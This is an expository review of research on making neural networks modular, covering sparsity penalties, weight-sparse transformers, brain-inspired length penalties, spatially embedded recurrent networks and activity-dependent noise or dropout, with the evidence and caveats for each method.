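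### Five arithmetic rules in one network

Filan and colleagues looked for groups in the wiring, while Shi and colleagues, in an October 2026 study, asked whether penalties make individual weights serve particular tasks. Their networks had three hidden layers of 300 units and received two seven-bit numbers, a and b. They had to compute five results at once: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b), keeping the last seven bits of each. Each result had its own block of seven outputs, and the networks trained on all five rules from the start. Shi and colleagues trained 30 networks in each condition.

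The penalty was the average of |w|^γ within each weight matrix, summed over the matrices, where γ = 1 gives L1 and γ = 2 gives L2. The main comparison used penalty strengths of 0, 1, 5 and 10, where 5 corresponds to λ = 1 in training.

The program set each of the 194,700 weights to zero, one at a time, and recorded how much each of the five results changed. For each rule, it then selected the most important quarter of the weights in each matrix, leaving out any with practically no effect. These weights form the rule's subnetwork. To test a subnetwork, the program set all the other weights to zero and measured accuracy as a share of the full network's accuracy on the same rule.

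Without a penalty, a rule's subnetwork contained about a quarter of all the weights, the share set by the selection method, and still lost part of its function. At a penalty strength of 1, the subnetworks were about as large but preserved their function much better. At a strength of 5, they were much smaller and performed nearly as well as the full networks. The smallest subnetwork for a(a + b) in the recombination tests contained about 1 per cent of the weights.

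Shi and colleagues also measured how exclusively each weight served one rule. If p₁ to p₅ are the shares of a weight's importance that go to the five rules, its score is

(Σp² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

A weight scores 0 if it matters equally to all five rules, 0.375 if it matters equally to two, and 1 if it matters to only one. A layer's score is the average over its selected weights, with more important weights counting for more.

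After 5,000 epochs without a penalty, the median scores for the weights leading into the three hidden layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. With a penalty of strength 1, the second and third layers reached 0.44 and 0.48. At strength 5, the third layer reached 0.88, up from 0.52 after 1,000 epochs. Doubling the strength to 10 brought no further gain (0.87). The first layer stayed comparatively unspecialised throughout, so the networks shared their early processing and separated the rules later.

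The penalty's exponent affected the subnetworks as the mathematics predicts. At strength 5, exponents of 0.5 and 1 produced small, specialised subnetworks, while L2 produced larger ones that preserved less of their function and were less specialised in the deeper layers. Part of L2's disadvantage may come from its weaker penalty on small weights at the same strength, since a weight of 0.05 contributes 0.05 to an L1 sum but only 0.0025 to an L2 sum.

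Shi and colleagues support the result with a proof for linear models. With an L1 penalty, such a model can keep exactly the inputs a task needs, provided the unneeded inputs are not too strongly correlated with the needed ones. Shi and colleagues suggest that early layers carry correlated signals useful to several rules, while later layers separate them. The proof does not cover training a full nonlinear network.

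Giving each rule its own output block probably helps the deepest layer to specialise. A unit in the last hidden layer can specialise in one rule by losing its connections to the other four blocks, which an L1 penalty encourages. All the weights leading into that unit then count as specialised too. Csordás and colleagues had found that sharing depends heavily on where the inputs and outputs are. A network with one shared output block and a signal for the current rule would be a harder test.

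The separation is also incomplete despite a score of 0.88, since keeping only one rule's subnetwork did not eliminate accuracy on the others. In another experiment, Shi and colleagues gave one rule five times the usual weight in the loss. In the most selective conditions, a subnetwork's relative accuracy on its own rule exceeded its average on the other rules by 0.16 to 0.19. They measured accuracy bit by bit, which limits how large this difference can be. Guessing gets about half the bits right, or more because some are predictable (the second-lowest bit of a square is always 0).

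The last test recombined the subnetworks, without retraining them, in two arrangements that should both give a(a + b). In one, the addition subnetwork computed a + b, and the program passed the result, together with a, to the multiplication subnetwork. In the other, separate subnetworks computed a² and ab, and the addition subnetwork added them. At strengths 5 and 10, both arrangements were at least as accurate as the full network at computing a(a + b).

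Recombining the subnetworks shows that they still work when an experimenter feeds them new inputs, but it is weaker evidence that the network itself is built from reusable parts. The program converted every intermediate result back into ordinary input bits, so each subnetwork only had to perform the operation it had learned on ordinary inputs. Recombination also worked without a penalty, though the subnetworks were larger. If the network had been combining its own addition and multiplication internally, one would not expect an outside combination to match or beat it.

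### Weight-sparse language models

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) took sparsity much further in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Unlike an L1 penalty, this method fixes the number of connections directly. A deleted weight can also come back if the next gradient step makes it large enough.

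The team then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, and searched each model for the smallest part that could perform each task. Like Csordás and colleagues, they used gradient descent to learn which parts to keep, but they masked single neurons and channels instead of weights. They fixed every deleted part at its average activity. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the full model severely harmed the model's performance on that circuit's task.

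The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later in the network, an attention head, a component that copies information from earlier in the text, uses the first signal to find the opening mark and the second to choose which mark to write. Understanding a circuit this well can reveal its weaknesses. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would make it misjudge the depth. This happened, and it also happened in dense models of similar ability.

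A small circuit is not necessarily a separate module. The string circuit uses 9 of its main components' 41 connections. The six main channels of the list circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network. In harder tasks, single nodes often took part in several computations. Damaging a circuit impairs its own task, but a double dissociation also requires that damage to each circuit spare the other's task.

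The circuits may also not show how the full model works. A 2026 follow-up, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but presented evidence that the circuits differ from the model's computations. A search over masks can find a small part of the model that solves the task in a way the full model does not. Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing the deleted parts at their averages is an imperfect test.

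In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single non-zero weights without choosing tasks in advance. They recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed and had a language model write a short rule describing those places. They then tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied. They counted a rule as good if this recovered at least three quarters of the weight's effect, and restoring the weight only where the rule didn't apply recovered no more than a quarter.

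| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse model of Python code | 15.0% |
| Sparse model of simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense model of simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense general model | 0.4% |

The two story models have the same architecture, so comparing them best isolates the effect of sparsity. Sparse training made individual weights much easier to describe, but about nine in ten of the surviving weights still had no reliable short description.

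At a fixed size, making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both, but Gao and colleagues estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of equal ability. They expected sparse models never to become as efficient as dense ones. Later work had not removed the limit on size. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) found interpretable circuits for concrete ideas in stories, but its model's small capacity restricted how abstract those ideas could be. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, it remains difficult to keep sparse models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

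## Penalising the length of connections

An L1 penalty is the same for weights of equal size wherever they are in the network, so it doesn't favour connections that form groups. A length penalty would be smaller for connections between neighbouring neurons, but neurons in an ordinary network have no positions, so none of them are neighbours.

Penalising the length of connections requires giving the units positions first, because ordinary training doesn't distinguish between different orderings of the units in a hidden layer. If two units swap places and keep their incoming and outgoing weights, the network's outputs and loss stay the same, as do the sums of its squared and absolute weights. A layer of 256 units has 256! equivalent orderings, a number with more than 500 digits.

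Jacobs and Jordan simulated networks that learned with a preference for short connections in their 1992 study, *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*. These networks tended to break tasks into subtasks, and subsystems of recurrent networks came to run more independently of one another. Units received inputs from small neighbourhoods and sent outputs to small neighbourhoods, much like the topographic maps in brains, where neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring stimuli. This is the earliest evidence that a length penalty can make networks modular without evolution, although a later failure to reproduce the result with other learning algorithms weakens it.

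### How brain-inspired modular training works

In *Seeing is Believing*, Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023) applied the idea to modern networks with brain-inspired modular training (BIMT). BIMT extends ordinary gradient descent by giving neurons positions, penalising connections according to their length, and swapping neurons' positions.

The positions are simple. Each layer is a row of evenly spaced units, A wide, and the rows lie a distance y apart. A connection's length is the sideways distance between its two units plus the gap between the rows:

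d = |x₁ − x₂| + y.

Training then minimises

L + λ(Σ d|w| + y Σ|b|),

where L is the task loss, the first sum runs over the weights w and the second over the biases b. This is an L1 penalty in which each weight's share grows with its length. Plain L1 removes a weight unless the task pulls on it harder than λ, and here the threshold becomes λd. With the settings for the formula experiments below, A = 2 and y = 0.1, the longest possible connection has a length of 2.1 and the shortest 0.1. The longest connection therefore has to be 21 times as useful to survive. Setting A to zero makes all connections equally long and turns the method back into plain L1.

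Gradient descent on this cost can get stuck with long connections. For example, a small network might have two inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, arranged in rows 0.1 apart, with the units in each row at positions 0 and 1. The network only has to copy each input to the output at the same position, but training has routed the left signal through the right hidden unit and the right signal through the left one. All four weights are 1. Each connection has a length of 1 + 0.1 = 1.1, so the cost is 4 × 1.1 = 4.4. If the two hidden units trade places, every connection has a length of 0.1 and the cost falls to 0.4. The outputs do not change, and the plain L1 sum stays at 4.

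A swap reaches the better arrangement in one step, but gradient descent would have to reach it gradually. Suppose it starts building a straight route for the left signal, using two new weights of size ε. If the units are linear, the new route carries ε × ε = ε² of the signal. Each of the two old weights can then shrink by about ε²/2, which saves 1.1ε² in total, but the new weights cost 0.2ε. At ε = 0.1, the saving is 0.011 and the cost is 0.02. The first small steps therefore increase the penalty, and they also leak some of each signal into the wrong output, so gradient descent keeps the crossed routes.

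Trying every ordering of a layer would take far too long, so BIMT tries moving only a few units in each layer, those whose incoming and outgoing weights have the largest sum of absolute values. It tries swapping each of these with every other unit in the layer and makes the swap that lowers the cost most, if any does. It does this only every 200 training steps. Inputs and outputs can usually move too.

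### Formulas, sums and digits

Liu and colleagues tested the parts of their method separately on a small regression problem. The network had to compute x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃ from four inputs. Plain L1 made the network fairly sparse, but they judged it neither modular nor as sparse as it could be. Adding either the length weighting or the swaps made the diagram of the network easier to read. The full method gave the simplest network, with two clearly parallel parts. Its error was slightly higher than without any penalty but lower than with plain L1.

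They judged modularity by looking at the diagrams and did not compute Q or a comparable score. Their pruning test, in which they deleted weights starting with the smallest and recorded how the error grew, is more objective. On this test, BIMT and the length-weighted penalty without swaps did equally well, and both beat plain L1.

A second problem had two outputs that shared no inputs, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. The BIMT network split into two parts, one for each output, with the relevant inputs moved next to each other. This is structural modularity that matches the problem, although plain L1 also encourages the removal of connections between unrelated inputs and outputs, and Liu and colleagues do not report how plain L1 does on this formula. In a third problem, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². One hidden layer ended up with three active units, one for each square,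 which the outputs shared. This is closer to the reuse that Csordás and colleagues had looked for and not found in ordinary networks, though there are few other economical ways for a network to compute these outputs.

The results for modular addition are harder to interpret. The network had to add two numbers modulo 59, and after training it looked like a tree with three branches. Removing one branch cut accuracy from 100 per cent to 15, 29 or 34 per cent, depending on the branch (chance is about 2 per cent). Liu and colleagues compare the branches to voters who correct each other's errors, but the sharp drop suggests that each branch supplies only part of the evidence. If each branch could find the answer alone and the majority decided, the other two would still agree after one was removed. The branches are visible modules in the wiring, but they all serve one task, so no double dissociation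 is possible.

They are also sensitive to the starting point. Random changes to the initial weights with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 led to a noticeably different final network, and other random starts gave different numbers of branches, usually odd. A BIMT diagram therefore shows one way to solve the task rather than a unique division of it.

Clean diagrams can also lead readers to the wrong explanation. When Liu and colleagues trained a network to combine permutations of four objects, nine units in its first layer remained active. The 3 × 3 matrices that can represent these permutations also have nine entries. But the best linear transformation they found from the matrices to the learned values left 56 per cent of the squared size of the values unexplained.

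The loss in performance was small in absolute terms. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5 to 98.0 per cent, and accuracy on modular addition stayed at 100 per cent. In relative terms, the error on the formula with two independent outputs rose by about a quarter. On the two other formulas with known structure, the error rose roughly eightfold and elevenfold, from very low levels.

### Recurrent networks with positions

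The 20 cognitive tasks offer a better test, because networks trained on them already develop functional clusters without any length penalty. *Growing Brains* applied BIMT to these tasks, using 400 recurrent units on a 20-by-20 grid and training them with an L1 penalty plus a second penalty for distance. By the end of training, only about 100 units mattered, most of them near the middle of the grid. Most strong connections were short, and a smaller group of longer ones probably linked different clusters.

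The researchers sorted the units into functional clusters by task variance, as in the 2019 study. They measured how many units had no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours, and how far each cluster spread across the grid. For comparison, they shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times. The BIMT network scored far better than its shuffled versions on both measures, while the networks trained with plain L1 or no penalty scored about the same as their shuffled versions.

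This result was to be expected for those two networks, because their training never used the units' positions on the grid, which come from arbitrary numbering. The test shows that BIMT puts similar units side by side, but it can't show that an L1 network has less modular wiring. A stronger test would rearrange the L1 network's units to make its connections as short as possible before comparing it with the BIMT network.

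BIMT also improved the trade-off between error and sparsity on the square grid. That advantage disappeared when the units were arranged in a line, and also on a set of 84 harder tasks, where BIMT only matched plain L1. The harder set matters because a network can solve the original 20 tasks even if each recurrent unit connects only to itself, so those tasks hardly require wiring between units. On the 84 tasks, similar units still ended up close together, without any loss of performance or sparsity.

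In the same year, Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues published a related study, announced in the MRC Cognition and Brain Sciences Unit's *AI system self-organises to develop features of brains of complex organisms* (2023). Their recurrent networks learned a simple task that requires one step of inference. The networks were spatially embedded, meaning that each unit had a fixed position, and training penalised longer connections more heavily. The penalty also took account of communicability, a measure of how easily signals can pass between two units by all direct and indirect routes. The trained networks were modular and had short paths between distant units, and units with similar functions lay close together. Despite this modularity, many units responded to a mixture of task variables.

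Later work includes *Paying the price for reach* (2025), which used a foraging task that requires memory and found that stronger penalties gave more modular networks with shorter connections, while accuracy stayed high. Networks of 100 or more units responded differently to strong penalties than networks of 50, so a penalty that works well at one size may not work at another. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* gave the units the positions of real brain regions. Only the spatially embedded networks predicted activity in brain scans, and only when the regions were in their true arrangement. A layout in which neighbours behave alike was not enough.

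A layout can also be wrong for a task. Adorante, Spieler and Levina (2026), in *The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity*, imposed local input wiring on networks that classified spoken digits and hand gestures. Local wiring improved accuracy over random wiring with the same number of connections, but only when neighbouring inputs carried related information, such as adjacent sound frequencies. Scrambling the order of the inputs removed the advantage. Because they imposed the wiring, the experiment doesn't show that a length penalty would produce it. But it suggests that when positions are fixed in advance, a length penalty may remove connections that the task needs. BIMT reduces that risk by letting inputs and outputs move.

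### Learning where the units should be

When the only effect of distance is a penalty, training the units' positions by gradient descent has a trivial solution. All the units move to one point, where every connection is short and the penalty no longer favours any pattern of wiring. BIMT avoids this because its units can only swap places within a fixed set of positions.

Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025), in *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, found another solution, which was to make distance useful. They used spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses, and made each pulse's delay proportional to the distance it travelled. Recognising spoken digits requires combining sounds from different moments, so a network can benefit from slow connections. To adjust a unit's position, training added up the effects a small move would have on all its delays.

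The researchers trained 20 networks with 128 hidden units for each setting. They compared plain L1 with an L1 penalty scaled by distance, applying both only to the weights. Q kept rising as the distance-scaled penalty grew stronger, but with plain L1 it rose at first and peaked before the strongest setting. At that setting, the networks trained with plain L1 no longer used their recurrent connections, and removing them all did not reduce accuracy. This may explain part of the difference, because Q is not very informative when it is measured on unused connections.

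Plain L1 did better than the distance-scaled penalty on a different measure, the weighted clustering coefficient, which the researchers corrected with shuffled weights. This coefficient is high when two units that connect to a third also connect to each other. Like the small wiring patterns that Chen and Murata counted, such triangles need not form separate groups, so the two findings do not conflict. Which penalty looks more brain-like therefore depends on the measure.

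Mészáros and colleagues also trained networks without a penalty and then deleted up to 30 per cent of the connections, starting with the longest. Networks that had learned positions lost less accuracy than networks that had learned each delay freely, and their Q rose more. The accuracy result suggests that the networks with learned positions relied more on short connections. The rise in Q is weaker evidence, because removing the longest links leaves mostly local ones, which raises Q even if the units are placed at random on a plane. A fair null model would place the units at random and remove the same share of connections.

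### Navigation learned from rewards

The clearest evidence that modules do different jobs comes from reinforcement learning. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025) trained small networks to move an agent through grid worlds. In two tasks, one on a flat grid and one in three dimensions, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. In another, it had to go to the correct one of two keys. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 units and received the positions of all objects relative to the agent.

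Soligo and colleagues changed the BIMT penalty to

λ Σ log((d − 0.95)|w| + 1).

Lengths ranged from 1 for a connection straight to the next layer to about 1.41 for the longest. Subtracting 0.95 turns these into 0.05 and 0.46, so for small weights the penalty on the longest connection is about nine times that on the shortest. The logarithm makes the penalty smaller for one large weight than for two weights of half the size, whereas L1 penalises both equally. The program also moved important units to positions with a lower penalty during training, then pruned the smallest weights and continued training without the penalty.

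As the penalty grew, the networks divided into two parts, one for horizontal movement and one for vertical movement. The horizontal coordinates of the objects fed the units that controlled left and right, and the vertical coordinates fed those that controlled up and down. In the key task, both parts kept using the input that identified the correct key, which both needed.

Soligo and colleagues tested the parts by setting all the weights and biases in one of them to −50, which effectively disabled it. In a three-dimensional network, this cut forward and backward moves by 83 per cent. In a network for the key task, disabling the up-down part cut up and down moves by 95 per cent. A less strongly penalised network was less cleanly divided. Disabling one part cut up and down moves by 91 per cent, but disabling the other cut left and right moves by only 42 per cent. In the obstacle tasks, disabling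 a part lowered the success rate without making each remaining action more likely to fail, so the other parts still worked. These results come close to a double dissociation, but they mostly measure how often the agent chose each action, not how well it performed separate tasks.

At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, average return fell by 11 and 12.5 per cent in the two obstacle tasks, but by only 0.8 per cent in the key task. The structure of the tasks may explain the difference. An obstacle blocks a step to the right only if it is in the same row as the agent, so the part of the network that controls horizontal moves also needs vertical information, which it cannot get in a fully separated network. The strongly penalised networks relied increasingly on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles, which kept the modules separate but made the agent worse at its task.

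Soligo and colleagues also trained a network to play Pong, a video game in which the paddle moves along a single axis. The network formed only one module. This is a useful control because a method that split every network regardless of task would probably have split this one.

### Finding modules or drawing them together

A network can look modular simply because its diagram is laid out well. Swaps on their own improve only the layout. They change no connections, so Q, the n-cut and the effect of removing any given unit stay the same. A plain L1 penalty does not depend on position, so swaps should not affect learning under it either, and the result is an ordinary L1 network with its units in a better order.

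The length weighting can do more because it changes which weights survive. In the pruning test by Liu and colleagues, the weighting improved on plain L1, and the swaps brought no further gain. Soligo and colleagues provide better evidence because they compared networks with and without each ingredient, using two measures that do not depend on the layout. The first was isolation, the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside the module. The second was how closely groups in the wiring matched groups of units whose activities vary together.

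At a given level of return, both the weighting and the relocation of units increased isolation, but by less as the penalty grew. Strong pressure towards sparsity isolates pathways whatever their length. Only the weighting improved the agreement between wiring and activity, and it did so without making the networks sparser at the same return, so the improvement isn't just a result of having fewer connections. Relocation seems to help by moving important connections to where they are penalised less, before the penalty can remove them. In these small networks, the complete method changes the wiring, but much of the isolation would have appeared with sparsity alone.

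An evaluation by a different researcher suggests a smaller benefit. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested whether BIMT makes it easier for a program to find the circuit, or part of a network, responsible for a particular ability. The networks classified handwritten digits. To find the circuit that detects closed loops, the program ran a network on a 3, replaced one unit's activity with its activity for an 8, and recorded how close the output came to the output for an 8. The units with the largest effects formed the circuit. The program also searched for a circuit that detects straight lines, using pairs such as 4 and 9.

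| Training method | Output gap, loops | Output gap, lines | Circuit sparsity, loops | Search time, loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% | 95.4 s |
| L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% | 94.3 s |
| L1 with swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 96.3% | 94.8 s |
| L1 weighted by length | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.2% | 94.3 s |
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% | 93.8 s |

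The output gap is the difference between the circuit's output and the full network's, so lower is better. Most of the improvement over an unpenalised network comes from plain L1. BIMT does clearly better than L1 on loops, but the two are practically equal on lines. BIMT produces sparser circuits, but it shortens the search time by less than 1 per cent for loops and about 2 per cent for lines.

Nainani trained only one network with each method, so the ranges in the table, which come from repeated samples of images, don't include variation between training runs. Comparing the rows for L1 and L1 with swaps gives a rough idea of how large that variation might be. Swaps alone should not change what a network learns, yet the gap was 0.39 lower on loops and 0.31 higher on lines with swaps. Since differences this large may arise between training runs, the advantage of BIMT on loops is suggestive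 at best. Nainani also suggests that training for sparsity may crowd several unrelated features into the same few units, which would make the circuits smaller but harder to understand.

Even when a length penalty changes the wiring, short connections need not form modules. Take a row of eight inputs and a row of eight hidden units, one unit apart. In one design, they form four separate blocks, in each of which two hidden units connect to the same two inputs. In another, they form a continuous chain with no natural boundaries. Each hidden unit connects to the input opposite and the next one along, except the last, which connects to the last two inputs. Both designs have 16 connections and the same total length, so if the weights are equal, the length penalty is the same for both. The blocks have a Q of 0.75, but the chain still gets 0.56 when a program cuts it into four arbitrary pieces.

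The length penalty produces local wiring, and whether that wiring forms separate groups depends on the task. The groups matched the parts of the independent formulas and the navigation tasks, where the parts are obvious. For a task whose parts are unknown, an experimenter would need to compare the modularity score Q with its value in networks that have equally short connections but no modules. Comparing with shuffled weights is too easy a test, because shuffling destroys the locality along with any grouping.

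### Small networks and the cost of swapping

All of these experiments used small networks. Liu and colleagues ran theirs on a laptop processor in at most two hours, and wrote that it was unclear whether the method would work on larger problems. The grid in *Growing Brains* had 400 units, the spiking networks 128, and the navigation networks 64 in their hidden layers. The 2024 evaluation used only handwritten digits.

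Swapping units is one of the obstacles to using this method on larger networks. Each round compares every important unit with every other unit in its layer, so the computation grows with the layer's width times the number of important units. In Nainani's tests, swaps raised the memory needed for training by almost half and lengthened training considerably. Soligo and colleagues found only a 17 per cent increase in training time, most of it due to the penalty itself, but their layers had 32 units.

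Transformers restrict swaps further. Their attention heads work independently, so a unit can only swap places with another in the same head, or a whole head with another head. Their layers also all read from and write to one shared list of numbers, so moving an entry in one layer means moving it in every layer. An order that shortens the wiring of one layer may therefore lengthen that of another. Liu and colleagues applied BIMT to a transformer with two layers and 32 numbers in the shared list, which learned to work out a multiplier from a single example and apply it to a new number. They removed the steps that normally rescale the activity between layers, because these interfered with sparsity. A network of that size could learn without them, but large transformers depend on such steps for stable training, and Liu and colleagues left combining them with BIMT for later work.

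## Noise and the cost of activity

L1 and length penalties depend only on the weights, so the penalty on a connection is the same whether the unit it comes from is active or silent. The effects of noise in the units and of penalties on their activity also depend on the signals that pass through the network.

Noise can produce modules in evolved systems. McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2023), in *Noisy dynamical systems evolve error correcting codes and modularity*, evolved Boolean networks, whose nodes are either 0 or 1. At each step, a node's next value depends on the values of a few other nodes, according to a lookup table. Noise flipped each node with a probability of about 1 per cent per step. One task consisted of two unrelated AND problems, each with its own inputs and output. With noise, the networks evolved into two unconnected parts, one for each problem. Without noise, but under otherwise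 identical conditions, they looked like random graphs. McCourt and colleagues suggest that extra connections give errors more ways to spread. An error in one part can't reach the other's output if the two are unconnected.

### Noise that grows with activity

Qian and colleagues tested whether noise has the same effect under gradient descent. Their networks had four inputs, three hidden layers of 32 units and four outputs. Each output had to follow its own randomly generated curve as a function of one input, so the task was really four unrelated problems. During training, the program added random noise to the activity h of every hidden unit, with an average of zero and a variance of

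σ²|h|^α.

With α = 0, the noise is the same size whatever the unit's activity. With α = 1, its variance is proportional to the activity, as in a Poisson process, which roughly describes the firing of some real neurons. With α = 2, the noise is multiplicative, so its typical size is a fixed fraction of the activity. The main experiments used σ = 0.1, so multiplicative noise was typically a tenth of the activity.

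The researchers looked for groups of units in each layer by comparing the units' incoming weights and computing the eigenvalues of a graph Laplacian, much as Filan and colleagues had done. Each separate group adds an eigenvalue near zero, so a layer with four groups has four small eigenvalues followed by a jump. Poisson-like and multiplicative noise both produced four groups, one for each input, while constant noise produced none.

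This is among the clearest evidence that gradient descent can find modular wiring without a penalty on connections. But the task is about as favourable to modularity as possible, since the four problems share no inputs or outputs, whereas the two halves of the retina task share an output.

### The extra loss from noise

The effect of the exponent follows from a short calculation. In a network with one hidden layer, the noise ηⱼ in hidden unit j reaches output i through the weight wᵢⱼ, so it shifts that output by Σⱼ wᵢⱼηⱼ. Squaring this sum gives terms such as wᵢⱼ²ηⱼ² and cross terms that contain the noise of two different units. The cross terms average to zero because the noise in different units is independent. The expected increase in the squared error is therefore

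ΔL = σ² Σ wᵢⱼ² |hⱼ|^α,

where the sum runs over all hidden units and outputs.

When α = 0, the noise doesn't depend on activity, and the extra loss is σ²Σw², an L2 penalty on the outgoing weights. A rotation that mixes two computations leaves this penalty unchanged, so constant noise doesn't favor keeping them separate. The network can also cut the extra loss to a quarter, without changing its outputs, by doubling its activity and halving its outgoing weights. This doesn't help against multiplicative noise, because the product w²h² stays the same.

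Qian and colleagues turned the formula into a penalty that needs no noise at all. The weighted-activity penalty adds up

Σ wᵢⱼ² hⱼ²

over all the layers, where wᵢⱼ is a weight leaving unit j. For deep networks this is an approximation, since it ignores what happens to the noise from one layer as it passes through later ones. It nevertheless produced the same four groups as multiplicative noise, and so did a version with |h| in place of h².

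The penalty also allowed mixing where the task required it. In one test, the network had to combine the second and third inputs before applying the four curves. The first layer then had three groups and the later layers had four. When the task instead combined two of the results at the end, every layer had four groups except the last, where the mixing took place.

Stronger noise separates the groups more clearly but makes the network less accurate. In tests on small networks, with five runs at each setting, the jump after the fourth eigenvalue grew as σ increased, but the error on new examples also rose, even when the researchers switched off the noise for testing. The main experiments used σ = 0.1, which was close to the best compromise. A deterministic penalty doesn't randomly disturb training, although a strong enough penalty would also interfere with learning the task.

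### Linear, tanh and ReLU units

Multiplicative noise does not separate computations in an ordinary linear network. Suppose two hidden units carry the signals a and b to separate outputs. The noise then adds σ²a² to the expected squared error of the first output and σ²b² to that of the second. If a 45-degree rotation mixes the signals, the noise adds σ²(a² + b²)/2 to the error of each output. The total is the same, so mixing only redistributes the error between the outputs.

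A ReLU unit passes on positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. (The main experiments used a leaky version that multiplies negative inputs by 0.1.) Rotating the activities of such units usually gives values that the units cannot produce, so mixing is no longer free. The analysis by Qian and colleagues approximates the penalty on a hidden unit, for a single example, as

(sum of squared incoming weights) × (slope of the activation function)² × (sum of squared outgoing weights).

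In a leaky ReLU unit, the squared slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0.01 otherwise, so the penalty depends strongly on which inputs activate the unit. The slope of tanh approaches zero for large inputs, which weakens the penalty when the unit responds most strongly. For small inputs, tanh is almost a straight line, so the problem with linear units returns. In the experiments, networks with tanh or the similar sigmoid function were less modular than those with ReLU, and networks with tanh were the least modular.

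The experiment with linear units is less conclusive. It used multiplicative noise and produced dense, non-modular wiring, but the network also had no biases and had to copy its inputs instead of learning four curves. Any of these differences might have contributed to the dense wiring.

Linear networks can separate their inputs in one special case, when only one input is non-zero at a time. Poisson-like noise is then equivalent to a penalty that multiplies each hidden unit's squared outgoing weights by its absolute incoming weights. Mixing two inputs by a rotation increases this penalty, as it does under plain L1. A linear network trained this way divided its hidden units between the inputs, so the form of the data can matter as much as the type of unit.

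### Dropout as multiplicative noise

Dropout switches off each unit with probability p. For a unit with activity h, this is the same as adding noise that equals −h with probability p and zero otherwise. The average squared noise is therefore ph², which grows with the square of the activity, as it does with multiplicative noise. Qian and colleagues found that dropout with p = 0.05 also produced modular wiring.

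The penalties match as well. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout*, calculated that in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, dropout adds

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ (squared outgoing weights of unit j) × (average squared activity of unit j)

to the squared error. This is the weighted-activity penalty. At p = 0.05 it is as strong as multiplicative noise with σ of about 0.23, more than twice the value in the main experiments.

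The formula also supports the suggestion by Lange and colleagues that dropout turns units into near-copies of each other. If one unit supplies a contribution of size s to an output, its penalty is proportional to s². If n units each supply s/n, the total is n(s/n)² = s²/n, so splitting the contribution among copies reduces the penalty. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, 2018) proved that in linear networks, dropout favours solutions in which every hidden unit has the same product of incoming and outgoing weight sizes. This spreads contributions evenly across units but doesn't determine which signals each unit carries. Groups in a network trained with dropout may therefore reflect separate computations, copies of one computation, or both. In the four-curve task, the groups matched the four inputs, so they were not just copies.

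### When the measure fails

The ReLU networks also became modular under a plain penalty on squared activity, without the weights. But this penalty left some dead units, which never become active. The weighted version avoids them because a unit with tiny outgoing weights adds almost nothing to the penalty, however active it is, so it can come back into use.

Dead units also distort the measurement. Before comparing units, the program rescales each unit's incoming weights to the same overall size. A unit whose weights have shrunk to almost zero then counts as much as any other, and its tiny remaining weights determine which group it joins.

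Qian and colleagues report that L1 made the networks so sparse that the eigenvalues became unstable. Sparse wiring can distort this measure even when the computations are perfectly separate. If two units serve the same curve but receive signals from entirely different units in the layer below, the program treats them as unrelated and may count too many groups.

L1's poor results in these experiments are partly due to how modularity was measured, as the simplest test shows. A linear network with 32 hidden units had to copy four inputs. The researchers classed the result of L1 training as sparse but not modular. If the L1 penalty covers both layers, the exact solution with the smallest penalty sends each input through its own hidden unit and leaves the other 28 unused. Splitting one signal between two units would raise its share of the penalty from 2 to 2.83. This solution keeps the inputs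 separate, but it doesn't divide the whole layer into four groups, whereas the weighted-activity penalty does.

### How many examples it takes to find the modules

To keep its four problems separate, a network has to learn from the examples that the first output does not depend on the second, third or fourth input. Qian and colleagues varied the number of independent inputs, D, and measured how many different training examples the network needed before D groups appeared. The required number of examples grew exponentially with D, even with the weighted-activity penalty.

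A counting argument gives the same growth:

1. An output that ignores an input has a slope of zero in that input's direction. To estimate the slopes in all D directions near a point, a learner needs roughly D other examples close to it.
2. The examples have to lie close enough together for the curves to look straight. Call the side of this small region d and the side of the whole input range L.
3. The small region fills a share (d/L)^D of the whole space, so N evenly spread examples put about N(d/L)^D inside it.
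4. Setting this number equal to D gives

N ~ D(L/d)^D.

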